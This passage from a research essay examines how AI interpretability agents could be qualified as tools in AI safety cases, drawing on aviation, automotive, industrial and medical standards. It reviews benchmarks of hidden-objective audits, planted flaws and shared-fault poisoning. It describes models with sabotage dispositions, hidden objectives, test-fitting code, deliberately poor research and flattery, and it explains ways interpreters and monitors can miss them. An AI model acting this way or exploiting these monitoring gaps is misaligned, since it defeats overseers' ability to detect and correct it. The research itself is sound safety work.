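People can verify a presence claim themselves, but with an absence claim they can easily think they have verified the interpreter's output when they haven't. In the earlier example with one million features, people reviewed every feature the interpreter flagged, but nobody read the roughly 998,800 it labelled harmless. Checking a random 5% of all features would catch any particular miss only 5% of the time, which is too low for TD1 and surely for TD2 as well. A developer who relies on an absence claim should therefore expect to qualify the interpreter, even if people review every feature it flags.

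Whether the interpreter needs TQL-5 or TQL-4 depends on what other work the developer cuts. If the interpreter only takes over the labelling, TQL-5 is enough. If the developer also shortens the red team's work because the interpreter found nothing, the interpreter needs TQL-4, which adds 24 objectives. A reviewer therefore needs to know which checks the developer dropped or reduced after the interpreter reported.

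Anthropic's interpretability sketch probably belongs in the last row of the table. Pothon places tools that generate configuration files or parameter data under criterion 1, along with code generators. The monitor's list of features to track is data of this kind, and a feature missing from the list is a gap in the deployed safeguard. People review the list before the monitor uses it, but they see only the flagged features. The strictest level also seems right when developers use an interpreter's findings to correct a model during training, because the interpreter's mistakes could then affect the finished weights.

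A developer might argue for T1 under IEC 61508 because the interpreter only supplies analysis for a safety case and never changes the model. That would exploit the gap that EL-Sayed criticises. The draft third edition would make this argument harder. For the most serious safety impact, an interpreter would need level 1 if people could catch its errors directly in its input or output, level 3 if nobody could catch them, and level 4 if its output also configured the monitor.

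### The case for lighter demands on checking tools

DO-178C is much easier on a tool that can only miss errors than on one that can insert them. The usual reason is that a missed fault does harm only if there is a fault to miss:

P(undetected fault) = P(fault) × P(tool misses it, if there is one)

Suppose engineers leave a serious fault in one program in 1,000 and an analysis tool misses 5% of such faults. One program in 20,000 then has a serious fault that the tool missed. A code generator that inserts a serious fault 5% of the time would leave one in one program in 20. Both tools have the same error rate, but the code generator's errors leave serious faults in 1,000 times as many programs. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 also kept TQL-5's requirements light to avoid discouraging engineers from using checking tools. ISO 26262 does not separate the two kinds of tool, since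 TI2 covers both tools that might introduce an error and tools that might fail to detect one.

A language model could be much more likely to contain a fault than aviation software, and an AI interpreter could be much more likely to miss it than a conventional checking tool. Aviation software is supposed to have few faults before a tool checks it, because level A software has to meet 71 objectives covering planning, development and verification. Language models do not go through a comparable process, which was the York group's main complaint about AI safety cases. Nobody knows how often training produces a dangerous disposition. If it happened in one model in ten, and an interpreter missed 5% of those cases, one model in 200 would have a dangerous disposition and still pass the check.

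The interpreter's miss rate could also be higher for the faults that the subject model has. Suppose someone has poisoned web text so that models trained on it treat a certain phrase as harmless. If the interpreter was trained on the same text, it may label the feature for that phrase as harmless. If one model in ten again has a fault, and the interpreter misses 50% of shared faults like this one, it would let through a faulty model one time in 20. It would then deserve no more trust than the code generator.

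When aviation engineers use a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, they already guard against errors shared by both tools. In Pothon's account of DO-330's guidance, they can do this by using separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches, and they have to consider any software libraries that both tools use. A subject model and an interpreter from the same company may share training data, training methods and even a base model. Using another company's interpreter would remove some of this overlap, but probably not all.

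The guidance also requires that the unqualified tool be unable to interfere with the tool that checks it. This is hard to arrange for an AI interpreter because it has to read material from the subject model. Text written by the subject model could influence the interpreter's judgement, whether or not the influence is deliberate.

An interpreter model can sometimes detect a fault it shares with the model it studies. A model that defers too much to users might still correctly label a feature for deference, because recognising a habit is different from avoiding it. The argument for lighter demands weakens only where the fault affects how the interpreter reads features. Developers could test for this by planting a flaw in a model organism, training one copy of the interpreter on the same data, and leaving another copy unchanged. If the trained copy misses the flaw more often, the difference shows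 how much the shared fault matters. Ordinary tests on model organisms may report miss rates that are too low, because the interpreter usually does not have the flaw that researchers planted in the subject model.

### What a qualification file would need

Under ISO 26262, a developer first plans how to use the tool. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel* lists what the plan must identify, which is the tool, its configuration, its use case, its execution environment, the highest ASIL involved and the qualification methods. A developer could provide most of this for an AI interpreter by recording the model version, prompts, settings and available experiments. The ASIL would need a substitute, since it applies to functions in vehicles. DO-330 requires users to consider how a tool's known problems affect the job. For an AI interpreter, these would include language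 models' tendency to report positive results selectively.

Stable requirements are harder to supply. A tool that checks code against a coding standard has clear requirements because the standard lists the rules. The requirement "flag every feature related to deception" is much less clear, because experts may disagree about whether a feature for tact counts, and the developer may change the definition after seeing some results. At TQL-4, the requirements have to describe all the tool's functions, and nobody can list everything a language model can do.

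The output may not be repeatable either, because a language model can describe the same feature differently each time. An interpreter that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Developers can run each test many times and report how often the interpreter passes. They can also save the labels from the search that the safety case relies on, so that everyone reviews the same ones. But repeated tests measure the interpreter's average performance, which may differ from its performance in that search.

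The development process is a problem from TQL-4 upwards. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement through the design to the code that carries it out. A language model's ability to recognise deception comes from training rather than from code written for that purpose. The interpreter's developer can document the training data and procedure, but cannot trace the requirement to particular weights in the same way.

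This rules out two of ISO 26262's four methods, at least in their usual form: evaluating how the maker developed the tool, and developing it under a safety standard. Confidence from past use is also difficult to establish. EL-Sayed calculates how long software must run without failing to support a claim of at most about one failure per million hours with 95% confidence:

1 − e^(−t/1,000,000) = 0.95, so t ≈ 3 million hours

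A single copy would need more than 340 years to collect the hours, but a thousand copies would need only about four months, so an AI company could plausibly do it. However, nobody would know whether those hours were free of failures. People often notice when a compiler fails because the resulting program misbehaves, but an AI interpreter may overlook a feature without producing any visible sign of the error.

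Pothon suggests a more gradual way to use experience. Developers first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and keep all their other checks. If their records show that some of those checks never find errors, they can propose dropping them and use the records to support qualification at TQL-4. For an AI interpreter, such records could be misleading because, if dangerous flaws are rare, a red team might find nothing for years while the interpreter misses half of those that occur.

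That leaves validation as the main method, which means testing the interpreter on cases with known answers. Its results may still not be good enough to justify cutting other checks. For tools that cannot meet TQL-4, Pothon describes a fallback in which the developer qualifies them at TQL-5 and claims credit only for the check the tool itself performs. An AI interpreter's search could then count as evidence in the safety case, but the red team would still have to do all its usual work. This seems the most reasonable use of the aviation rules for current interpreters, provided the developer can write requirements clear enough to test.

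Engineers can sometimes avoid qualifying a complicated tool by qualifying a separate program that checks its output. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a verification tool could produce a proof for such a program to check. This approach could help with an AI interpreter only where its findings come in a form that a simple program can check.

### Recent work on qualifying AI tools

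Language models that write safety-critical code face similar obstacles. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concludes that a model writing code for systems that combine software with physical machinery would need the strictest category of qualification, because its code might contain bugs. Each new version would need qualifying again, which is slow and expensive. An AI interpreter would also need requalifying with each new version, even where it falls into a less strict category.

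Standards bodies are also revising IEC 61508 to address AI. The draft third edition of its software part covers support tools and refers to AI-related classes of software technology, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Class I is roughly AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough but suitable extra methods exist, and class III is AI for which no such methods are known. In the draft of part 1, which BSI also put out for comment, the standard applies to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. iTeh Standards' catalogue page for the draft software part, *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025), listed it as not yet published, with a publication date of 14 September 2026.

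A language model used as an interpreter would hardly fit class I because of the problems with its requirements and development process. To place it in class II, a developer would have to show that other methods can compensate for these problems. Good test results would help, but the developer would also need to explain why those results apply to faults that the interpreter and the subject model might share.

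## How regulators match the required evidence to the decision at stake

The tool standards in aviation and industry are based on what kind of error a tool could make and who would catch it. Regulators in medicine and spaceflight start from the decision. They often have to judge a computer simulation that a company wants to use in place of a physical test, and they expect more evidence about the simulation when more depends on it, so the same simulation can be good enough for one decision and not for another. This approach suits AI interpreters because a finding might be a minor point in one safety case and the whole basis of another.

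### V&V 40, step by step

V&V 40 (verification and validation) is a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computational models of medical devices. According to ASME's *Fact Sheet Modeling and Simulation*, a model's credibility should be proportional to how much people rely on it as evidence for a decision and to the consequences if that decision is wrong.

Suppose a company has designed a stent, a small metal tube that holds an artery open, and has a simulation of the stress on the metal. It would go through these steps:

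1. Question of interest: the company states what it needs to know, such as whether any size of the stent will crack within ten years.
2. Context of use: it specifies what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. The simulation might only pick out the size under most stress, which engineers then test in a laboratory, or it might replace the laboratory test.
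3. Model risk: it combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequence of an error. A cracked stent could kill a patient either way, but the simulation has far more influence if nobody tests a real stent.
4. Credibility goals: it decides how rigorous the evidence must be on each of 13 credibility factors, with stricter goals for higher model risk.
5. Plan and execution: it plans the work that should meet these goals, and does it.
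6. Adequacy: it judges whether the results make the simulation credible for this context of use.

ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* explains that the 13 factors come under verification, validation and applicability. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with physical tests. Applicability is how relevant those tests are to the context of use. For example, a test on a straight stent may reveal little about one in a curved artery. ASME describes V&V 40 as a framework for working out how much rigour a model needs, not a manual for any particular device, so the company has to choose its own goals and defend them.

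CompBioMed, a European centre for computational biomedicine, published a flow chart of the process that ends with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the simulation is credible. If it isn't, the company can do more validation or rely on the simulation less by testing real stents.

The best source for exact definitions of model risk is ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an international guideline that adapts V&V 40 to drugs and also covers machine learning. It defines a model's influence as the intended weight of its results in the decision, given the other evidence. Developers rate influence as low, medium or high, and it is generally high if the model is the only source of support. They rate the consequence of a wrong decision on the same scale, considering how severe the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it. If both ratings are high,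 the model risk is high. If they differ, the more influential rating may determine the model risk, and the developer has to justify the choice.

### What NASA and the FDA do differently

NASA decided to write a standard for models and simulations after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 (Babula, Bertch and colleagues, *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*). During the flight, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam using a model calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller. Under V&V 40, this would be a failure of applicability. NASA published the first permanent version of its standard in 2008 and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, in 2024.

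V&V 40 ends in a yes or a no, whereas NASA's engineers give decision-makers a set of scores. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes a scale from level 0, for insufficient evidence, to level 4. A model reaches level 4 for validation only if all its outputs compare well with data from across the real system's full operation. Engineers report scores for the model's capability and for its results, often on spider charts. *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, by the simulation software company ESRD, calls these charts ordinal assessments of process maturity, meaning that level 4 is better than level 2 but neither level gives an error rate. The scores help a manager see, for example, that a model is well documented and poorly validated, but the manager still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

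The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, stays closer to V&V 40. RAPS (2022), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that FDA staff had found that companies often submitted models without a clear rationale for believing them. The agency responded with *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A company can follow this guidance by following V&V 40, according to ICCVAM's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), slides from a US government webinar. The slides also note that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled laboratory tests planned for the purpose. The FDA's framework is broader, so a company without such tests can argue from other evidence, such as data from patients.

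The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine-learning and AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA proposed a separate framework for AI in January 2025. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, or office work that has no effect on patients or on the reliability of a study. The agency drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions that included AI between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The draft has seven steps:

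1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use for the AI model.
3. Assess the AI model risk.
4. Develop a plan to establish the model's credibility in that context. The plan describes the model, its data and training, and how the company will evaluate it.
5. Execute the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

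In June 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft and "not for implementation", and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left. She quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, as saying it was unclear who now led AI efforts across the agency. In July the FDA's drug centre announced plans for other guidance, on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Any final version of the draft may appear under another name, because the FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" for AI under an executive order.

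The FDA's more detailed advice on AI is still a draft, but the ideas behind the first three steps have a firmer status. ICH adopted its guideline in January 2026, and the FDA has issued it as final guidance. Context of use and model risk are therefore established terms for models in drug development, including AI models.

### The same absence claim in two safety cases

Suppose a developer wants to deploy a model as a coding agent with access to the company's own systems. An AI interpreter has searched the model and reports that it has no disposition to sabotage. In one version of the safety case, this absence claim is the sole ground for deployment. In the other, the developer also has results from a red team and records from a trial period with restricted access. Using ICH's definitions, the ratings might look like this:

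| | Sole ground | One of three lines of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Will the agent sabotage the company's systems? | The same |
| Context of use | The finding decides the matter | The developer weighs the finding against the red team's results and the trial records |
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium or high |

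The extra evidence lowers the interpreter's influence but not the consequence of a wrong decision. A cautious reviewer could still rate the model risk as high, because the higher of the two ratings may determine the result. To lower the consequence, the developer would have to change the deployment, for example by giving the agent access to fewer systems.

A developer also has an incentive to understate the interpreter's influence, because a lower rating means less validation. A reviewer can check the rating by asking whether the developer would still deploy the model without the interpreter's finding. If not, the influence is not low, even if the safety case lists many other lines of evidence.

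Ratings don't translate directly into an amount of testing, so it helps to add some numbers. Suppose one model in ten has a disposition to sabotage, and the developer accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance that a model has this disposition and still passes. If the interpreter's finding is the sole ground, its miss rate *m* has to satisfy

0.1 × m ≤ 0.001, so m ≤ 1%

Testing the interpreter on model organisms could provide the evidence. Even if it caught every one, the developer would need enough of them to rule out a higher miss rate with 95% confidence:

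0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

Now suppose that the red team and the trial together miss 10% of models with the disposition. The interpreter can then afford a higher miss rate, and the developer needs far fewer tests:

0.1 × 0.1 × m ≤ 0.001, so m ≤ 10%

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29

Much of this saving could disappear in practice. In the second calculation, *m* is the miss rate on models that get past both the red team and the trial, so the 29 model organisms must also get past both. If only one in ten does, the developer has to make about 290 to find 29. It could instead train models to evade the red team, but it would then have to argue that these resemble models that evade it naturally.

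Current interpreters may not be close to either target. In AuditBench, the investigator failed to identify the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs even with the best tool. At that miss rate, the red team and the trial would have to miss no more than 2.4% of models with the disposition. AuditBench's 56 models are also too few to demonstrate a 1% miss rate.

The FDA has been fairly lenient about a similar problem in drug testing. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests, such as cell cultures and computer models. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, a method nobody has formally validated may still help address a specific toxicity concern when reviewers weigh all the evidence together. On this approach, a reviewer could consider an unvalidated finding in the second safety case. But without validation there is no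 figure for *m*, so the red team and the trial would have to meet the one-in-1,000 target by themselves.

### Which steps carry over to an AI interpreter

In its 2025 draft on AI, the FDA borrows the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk from V&V 40, a standard that ASME developed for physics-based models. These steps depend more on the decision and its consequences than on how the model works, so they apply to an AI interpreter with little change.

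On a scale of low, medium and high, a developer could rate both the death of one patient and a catastrophe that kills thousands as "high". Buhl and colleagues avoid this in their sketch by stating a numerical limit on the yearly risk of a catastrophe. A safety case that uses model risk should add a limit of this kind to the rating scale.

The credibility factors are harder to carry over.

| V&V 40 factors | For a stent simulation | For an AI interpreter |
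|---|---|---|
| Software quality, use error | Test the program and check how engineers set it up | Much the same, with checks on the prompts and on the code that extracts activations |
| Numerical code verification, discretisation error, solver error | Compare the program with known solutions and refine the calculation | No close equivalent, though repeated runs show how much the reports vary |
| Model form, model inputs | Check the equations and the properties of the metal | No equations to check, but developers can check which activations and text the interpreter receives |
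| Test samples, test conditions, equivalence of inputs, output comparison | Measure real stents under known loads and compare | Possible only where people know or can measure the right answer |
| Relevance of the quantities measured, relevance of the tests to the context of use | Show that the laboratory tests resemble conditions in the artery | Show that the test cases resemble the flaws that matter |

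Engineers who simulate a stent know the equations for stress in metal, so if the simulation matches measurements of three sizes, they have reason to trust it for a fourth size in between. No comparable theory exists for AI interpreters. An interpreter that finds a planted tendency to flatter users may miss a disposition to sabotage, so developers have to test each kind of flaw separately.

Getting measurements to check a claim against is a problem mainly for absence claims. Researchers can check a presence claim by steering the feature, much as an engineer would test a stent by loading it. For an absence claim, they can measure how often the interpreter misses flaws planted in model organisms, but nobody knows whether the subject model has such flaws. An absence claim therefore could not reach level 4 for validation on NASA's scale.

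Medical AI is often easier to check. If a model predicts which patients will react badly to a drug, researchers can later compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. When an AI interpreter misses something in the model it is studying, developers may never see an outcome that reveals the miss.

Medical engineers also lack a perfect comparison, since a laboratory rig is not a human artery, yet regulators accept evidence from rigs. But engineers can study how the two differ, for instance by examining stents removed from patients. Researchers have few confirmed examples of dangerous dispositions that arose naturally, so they can do little to compare them with planted ones. An absence claim therefore depends mostly on the applicability factors. If the planted flaws are of the wrong kind, catching all 299 of them would be weak evidence that the interpreter can detect the dangerous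 ones.

The later steps of the FDA's draft can be applied to an interpreter because they need neither equations nor measurements. A developer can write the plan before testing the interpreter, state an acceptable miss rate, and report every deviation. This may matter more for an interpreter than for a stent simulation, because the requirements for an interpreter are vaguer. The developer can also judge whether the evidence is adequate, provided that it is willing to conclude that it isn't. On present evidence, an absence claim should be judged inadequate when it is the sole ground for deploying a dangerous model. The same claim could be adequate as one of three lines of evidence if the other two nearly meet the target without it.

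Regulators are also looking for alternatives where they cannot test everything. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, summarised in *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The centre is considering evaluating these devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate doctors, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour and then under realistic clinical conditions. Developers could evaluate an interpreter in a similar way, although the second stage would be difficult without known answers.

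The device centre also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes sense if monitoring reveals mistakes while they can still be corrected. A doctor who reviews a sample of an AI device's diagnoses, for example, can spot the wrong ones and treat those patients differently. But if an interpreter misses a disposition to sabotage, the first visible sign may be the sabotage itself. Before relying on later monitoring, a developer would therefore need other safeguards that limit the damage.

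## Testing how often the interpreter is right

Developers can measure an AI interpreter's accuracy only on cases where somebody knows the answer. Researchers have taken such answers from published human analyses, small networks built to carry out a known program, measurements of a model's behaviour, and flaws they planted themselves. Most of these tests assess one of two subclaims: that the interpreter missed few concerning items, or that its descriptions of the model's parts match what those parts cause.

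### Agreement with published human analyses

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained. Two of the circuits complete sentences like "Ann and Tom went out for lunch, and Tom passed the menu to" with the name that has appeared only once. The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. Most of the components are attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one word's position to another's. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, such as activation patching or checking which words a head attends to. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each answer matched.

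The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but seldom completely. It did not consistently beat a one-shot baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained each component in a single pass. The extra experiments may still have been useful, because the comparison covers only the final explanation and gives the agent no credit for ruling out alternatives that the one-shot system never considered.

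Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, which attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts. The head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. An interpreter that rejected the label would have lost marks for what may have been the better answer.

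Memory of published results, by contrast, raises the scores. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for completing names, it listed the heads by position and gave their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reviewer reading its explanations would probably not have noticed. For another task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

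To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, so it must have used the evidence. If it had only recited what it remembered, it would have done almost as well with pure noise (α = 1). Accuracy barely fell at lower noise levels, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it recovered the pattern from the noisy results.

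Agreement with human analyses supports the subclaim about descriptions, but only for circuits that people have already studied. It provides no evidence of coverage, because the researchers told the agent which components to examine. In a safety case, the interpreter would mostly analyze circuits that nobody has written about, so it could not rely on remembering published analyses and may well do worse.

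### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. The researchers swap the first set between two heads, measure how much the model's predictions of the next word change, and then do the same with the second set. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes:

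d = ½ × (√J₁ + √J₂)

J₁ and J₂ are the Jensen–Shannon divergences for the two swaps. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if a swap changes nothing.

An interpreter that groups heads correctly should put heads with small distances together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is then

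s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, for example, the score is 0.33. Scores near 1 indicate tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The average scores for five of the tasks were:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
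| Completing names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random on every task, but on average they did not match the published groups on any task. The one-shot baseline scored about as well as the agent. The agent's best run beat the published groups on three tasks, so a developer could use the test to choose among several runs. On four of the five tasks, groups with higher scores also tended to agree more closely with the published ones.

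The swap test can show that certain heads belong together, but not what they do. An interpreter could correctly group every head that helps the model deceive people and then label the group "politeness". It would still get an excellent score, but a monitor that relied on the label would ignore the whole group. The test therefore supports only part of the subclaim about descriptions.

### Circuits built from known programs

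Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, build circuits whose functions they know, which avoids relying on doubtful human labels or on papers the interpreter may remember. Each circuit starts as a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. A compiler turns the program into a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and further training makes its weights more natural while keeping each component's role. The benchmark has 84 of these circuits with 163 components. Each component has a short description of its role and one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a particular token.

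Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. The researchers ran it with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
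| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components share a tag and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are more relevant to a safety case. Two AI judges rated each description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the researchers kept the lower rating. On a sample, the judges agreed well with people. The best model scored 0.59, so many of its descriptions were wrong or incomplete.

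Most errors occurred when the models tested their hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run, while Claude's code nearly always ran. More recent models may well write code that fails less often, but that alone would not improve their choice of tests.

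Khan and colleagues also compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both described the task correctly about 77% of the time. However, Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent could therefore score well on this measure by guessing from behaviour, which would not reveal a disposition that the behaviour doesn't show.

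The researchers then tested three of the models on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. People rated each model's descriptions of the circuit's ten components. Claude got eight correct and two partly correct, and GPT-5.4 got six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had given the best explanations of the artificial circuits, got one correct and seven wrong, often because it treated signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the change in ranking is a reason to doubt that the interpreter with the best benchmark score will also be the best on a real model.

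### Predictions that researchers can check

Nobody knows the true cause of most behaviour in real models. Researchers can still test whether an interpreter's reading of the activations helps to predict a model's behaviour, because they can measure that behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated pipeline for this test (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). One agent looks for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and edits the prompt to find out what causes it. If misleading parameter names cause the mistake, renaming the parameters should prevent it. The pipeline measures the effect of each edit by sampling 30 responses for each version of the prompt.

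A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then sees the original transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also query one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two subject models and for predictors from three model families.

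The tools sometimes helped. In one case a tool's output suggested that the model was generating a random whole number between two limits, which helped the agent trace an error to the parameter names. In other cases the output left out the relevant information or misled the agent. The descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the cause led to the behaviour. Both were usually already visible in the transcript.

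Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence until someone tests them experimentally. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which often includes case studies using the tools in its system cards. They point out that most of those case studies don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript. Without that comparison, a reviewer can't tell how much the internal evidence added.

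*Would this change your answer?* also gives reasons why the tools might do better in real audits. The behaviours in its pipeline are mostly simple. System cards often address whether a model believed something, such as that it was in a test, and editing a prompt may not settle that. The pipeline tests claims about behaviour rather than internal computation, so it supports the subclaim about descriptions only where a description implies something about what the model will do. Because it can run on real user conversations, it could also provide some evidence that descriptions hold in deployment, which most other tests do not.

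A natural language autoencoder's description of an activation can also be partly false and still be good enough to rebuild the activation from. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by having a model score the true account of an activation against alternatives. The true account scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

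A description might correctly mention that the user is asking about trains but wrongly add that the model suspects a test. The part about trains could be enough to distinguish this activation from the others. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on phrases about the model suspecting a test, such as "safety evaluation context". Such a phrase could be right, but good reconstruction is not much evidence that it is.

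Training the tool for longer may not help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether the tool's descriptions can bring out knowledge that a model has not revealed, show whether a hint misled it, and expose something it made up without saying so. All the scores rose early in training, but some could fall with further training. Using activations from several layers and positions reduced the number of false claims and improved the scores. Developers should probably use auditing tests like these to decide when to stop training such a tool.

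### Planted flaws

Researchers measure miss rates with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, a red team trained a model to have a hidden objective connected with exploiting its reward signal, and four teams of people tried to discover it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. But people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

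AI agents can start each attempt afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the objective. However, it had used this same test to develop the agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

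A separate agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although people had to review the transcripts it picked out. According to a commenter on the post, the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and code written only to pass particular tests. If an interpreter misses dangerous flaws more often than others, its average miss rate understates how often it misses the flaws that matter most to a safety case.

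AuditBench provides a cleaner comparison of internal tools with ordinary conversation, because the same investigator attempts the same models with and without each tool. The five internal tools helped on average with only one of the four groups of models:

| How the models learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | 6.7 points higher |
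| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

In the first group, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best tool that did not use internals reached 86.6% on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document method on the earlier hidden-objective game, which may be why interpretability tools also helped there.

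Some tools clearly succeeded on particular models, which the averages don't show. On models trained on documents to express scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but two tools that work only with text reached 15. On models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, no internal tool helped, but a tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Developers building a layered defence would want to know which flaws only internal tools can find, and neither example includes one.

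An interpreter can also fail when its tool works. On models that cheat by writing code to fit particular test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output format of programming contests, but the interpreter responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. With honesty steering, which is meant to make the model more truthful, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the interpreter followed false leads. Its overall success rate was 22.3% with this steering, compared with 35.5% with conversation alone. Developers therefore need to test the interpreter and its tools together.

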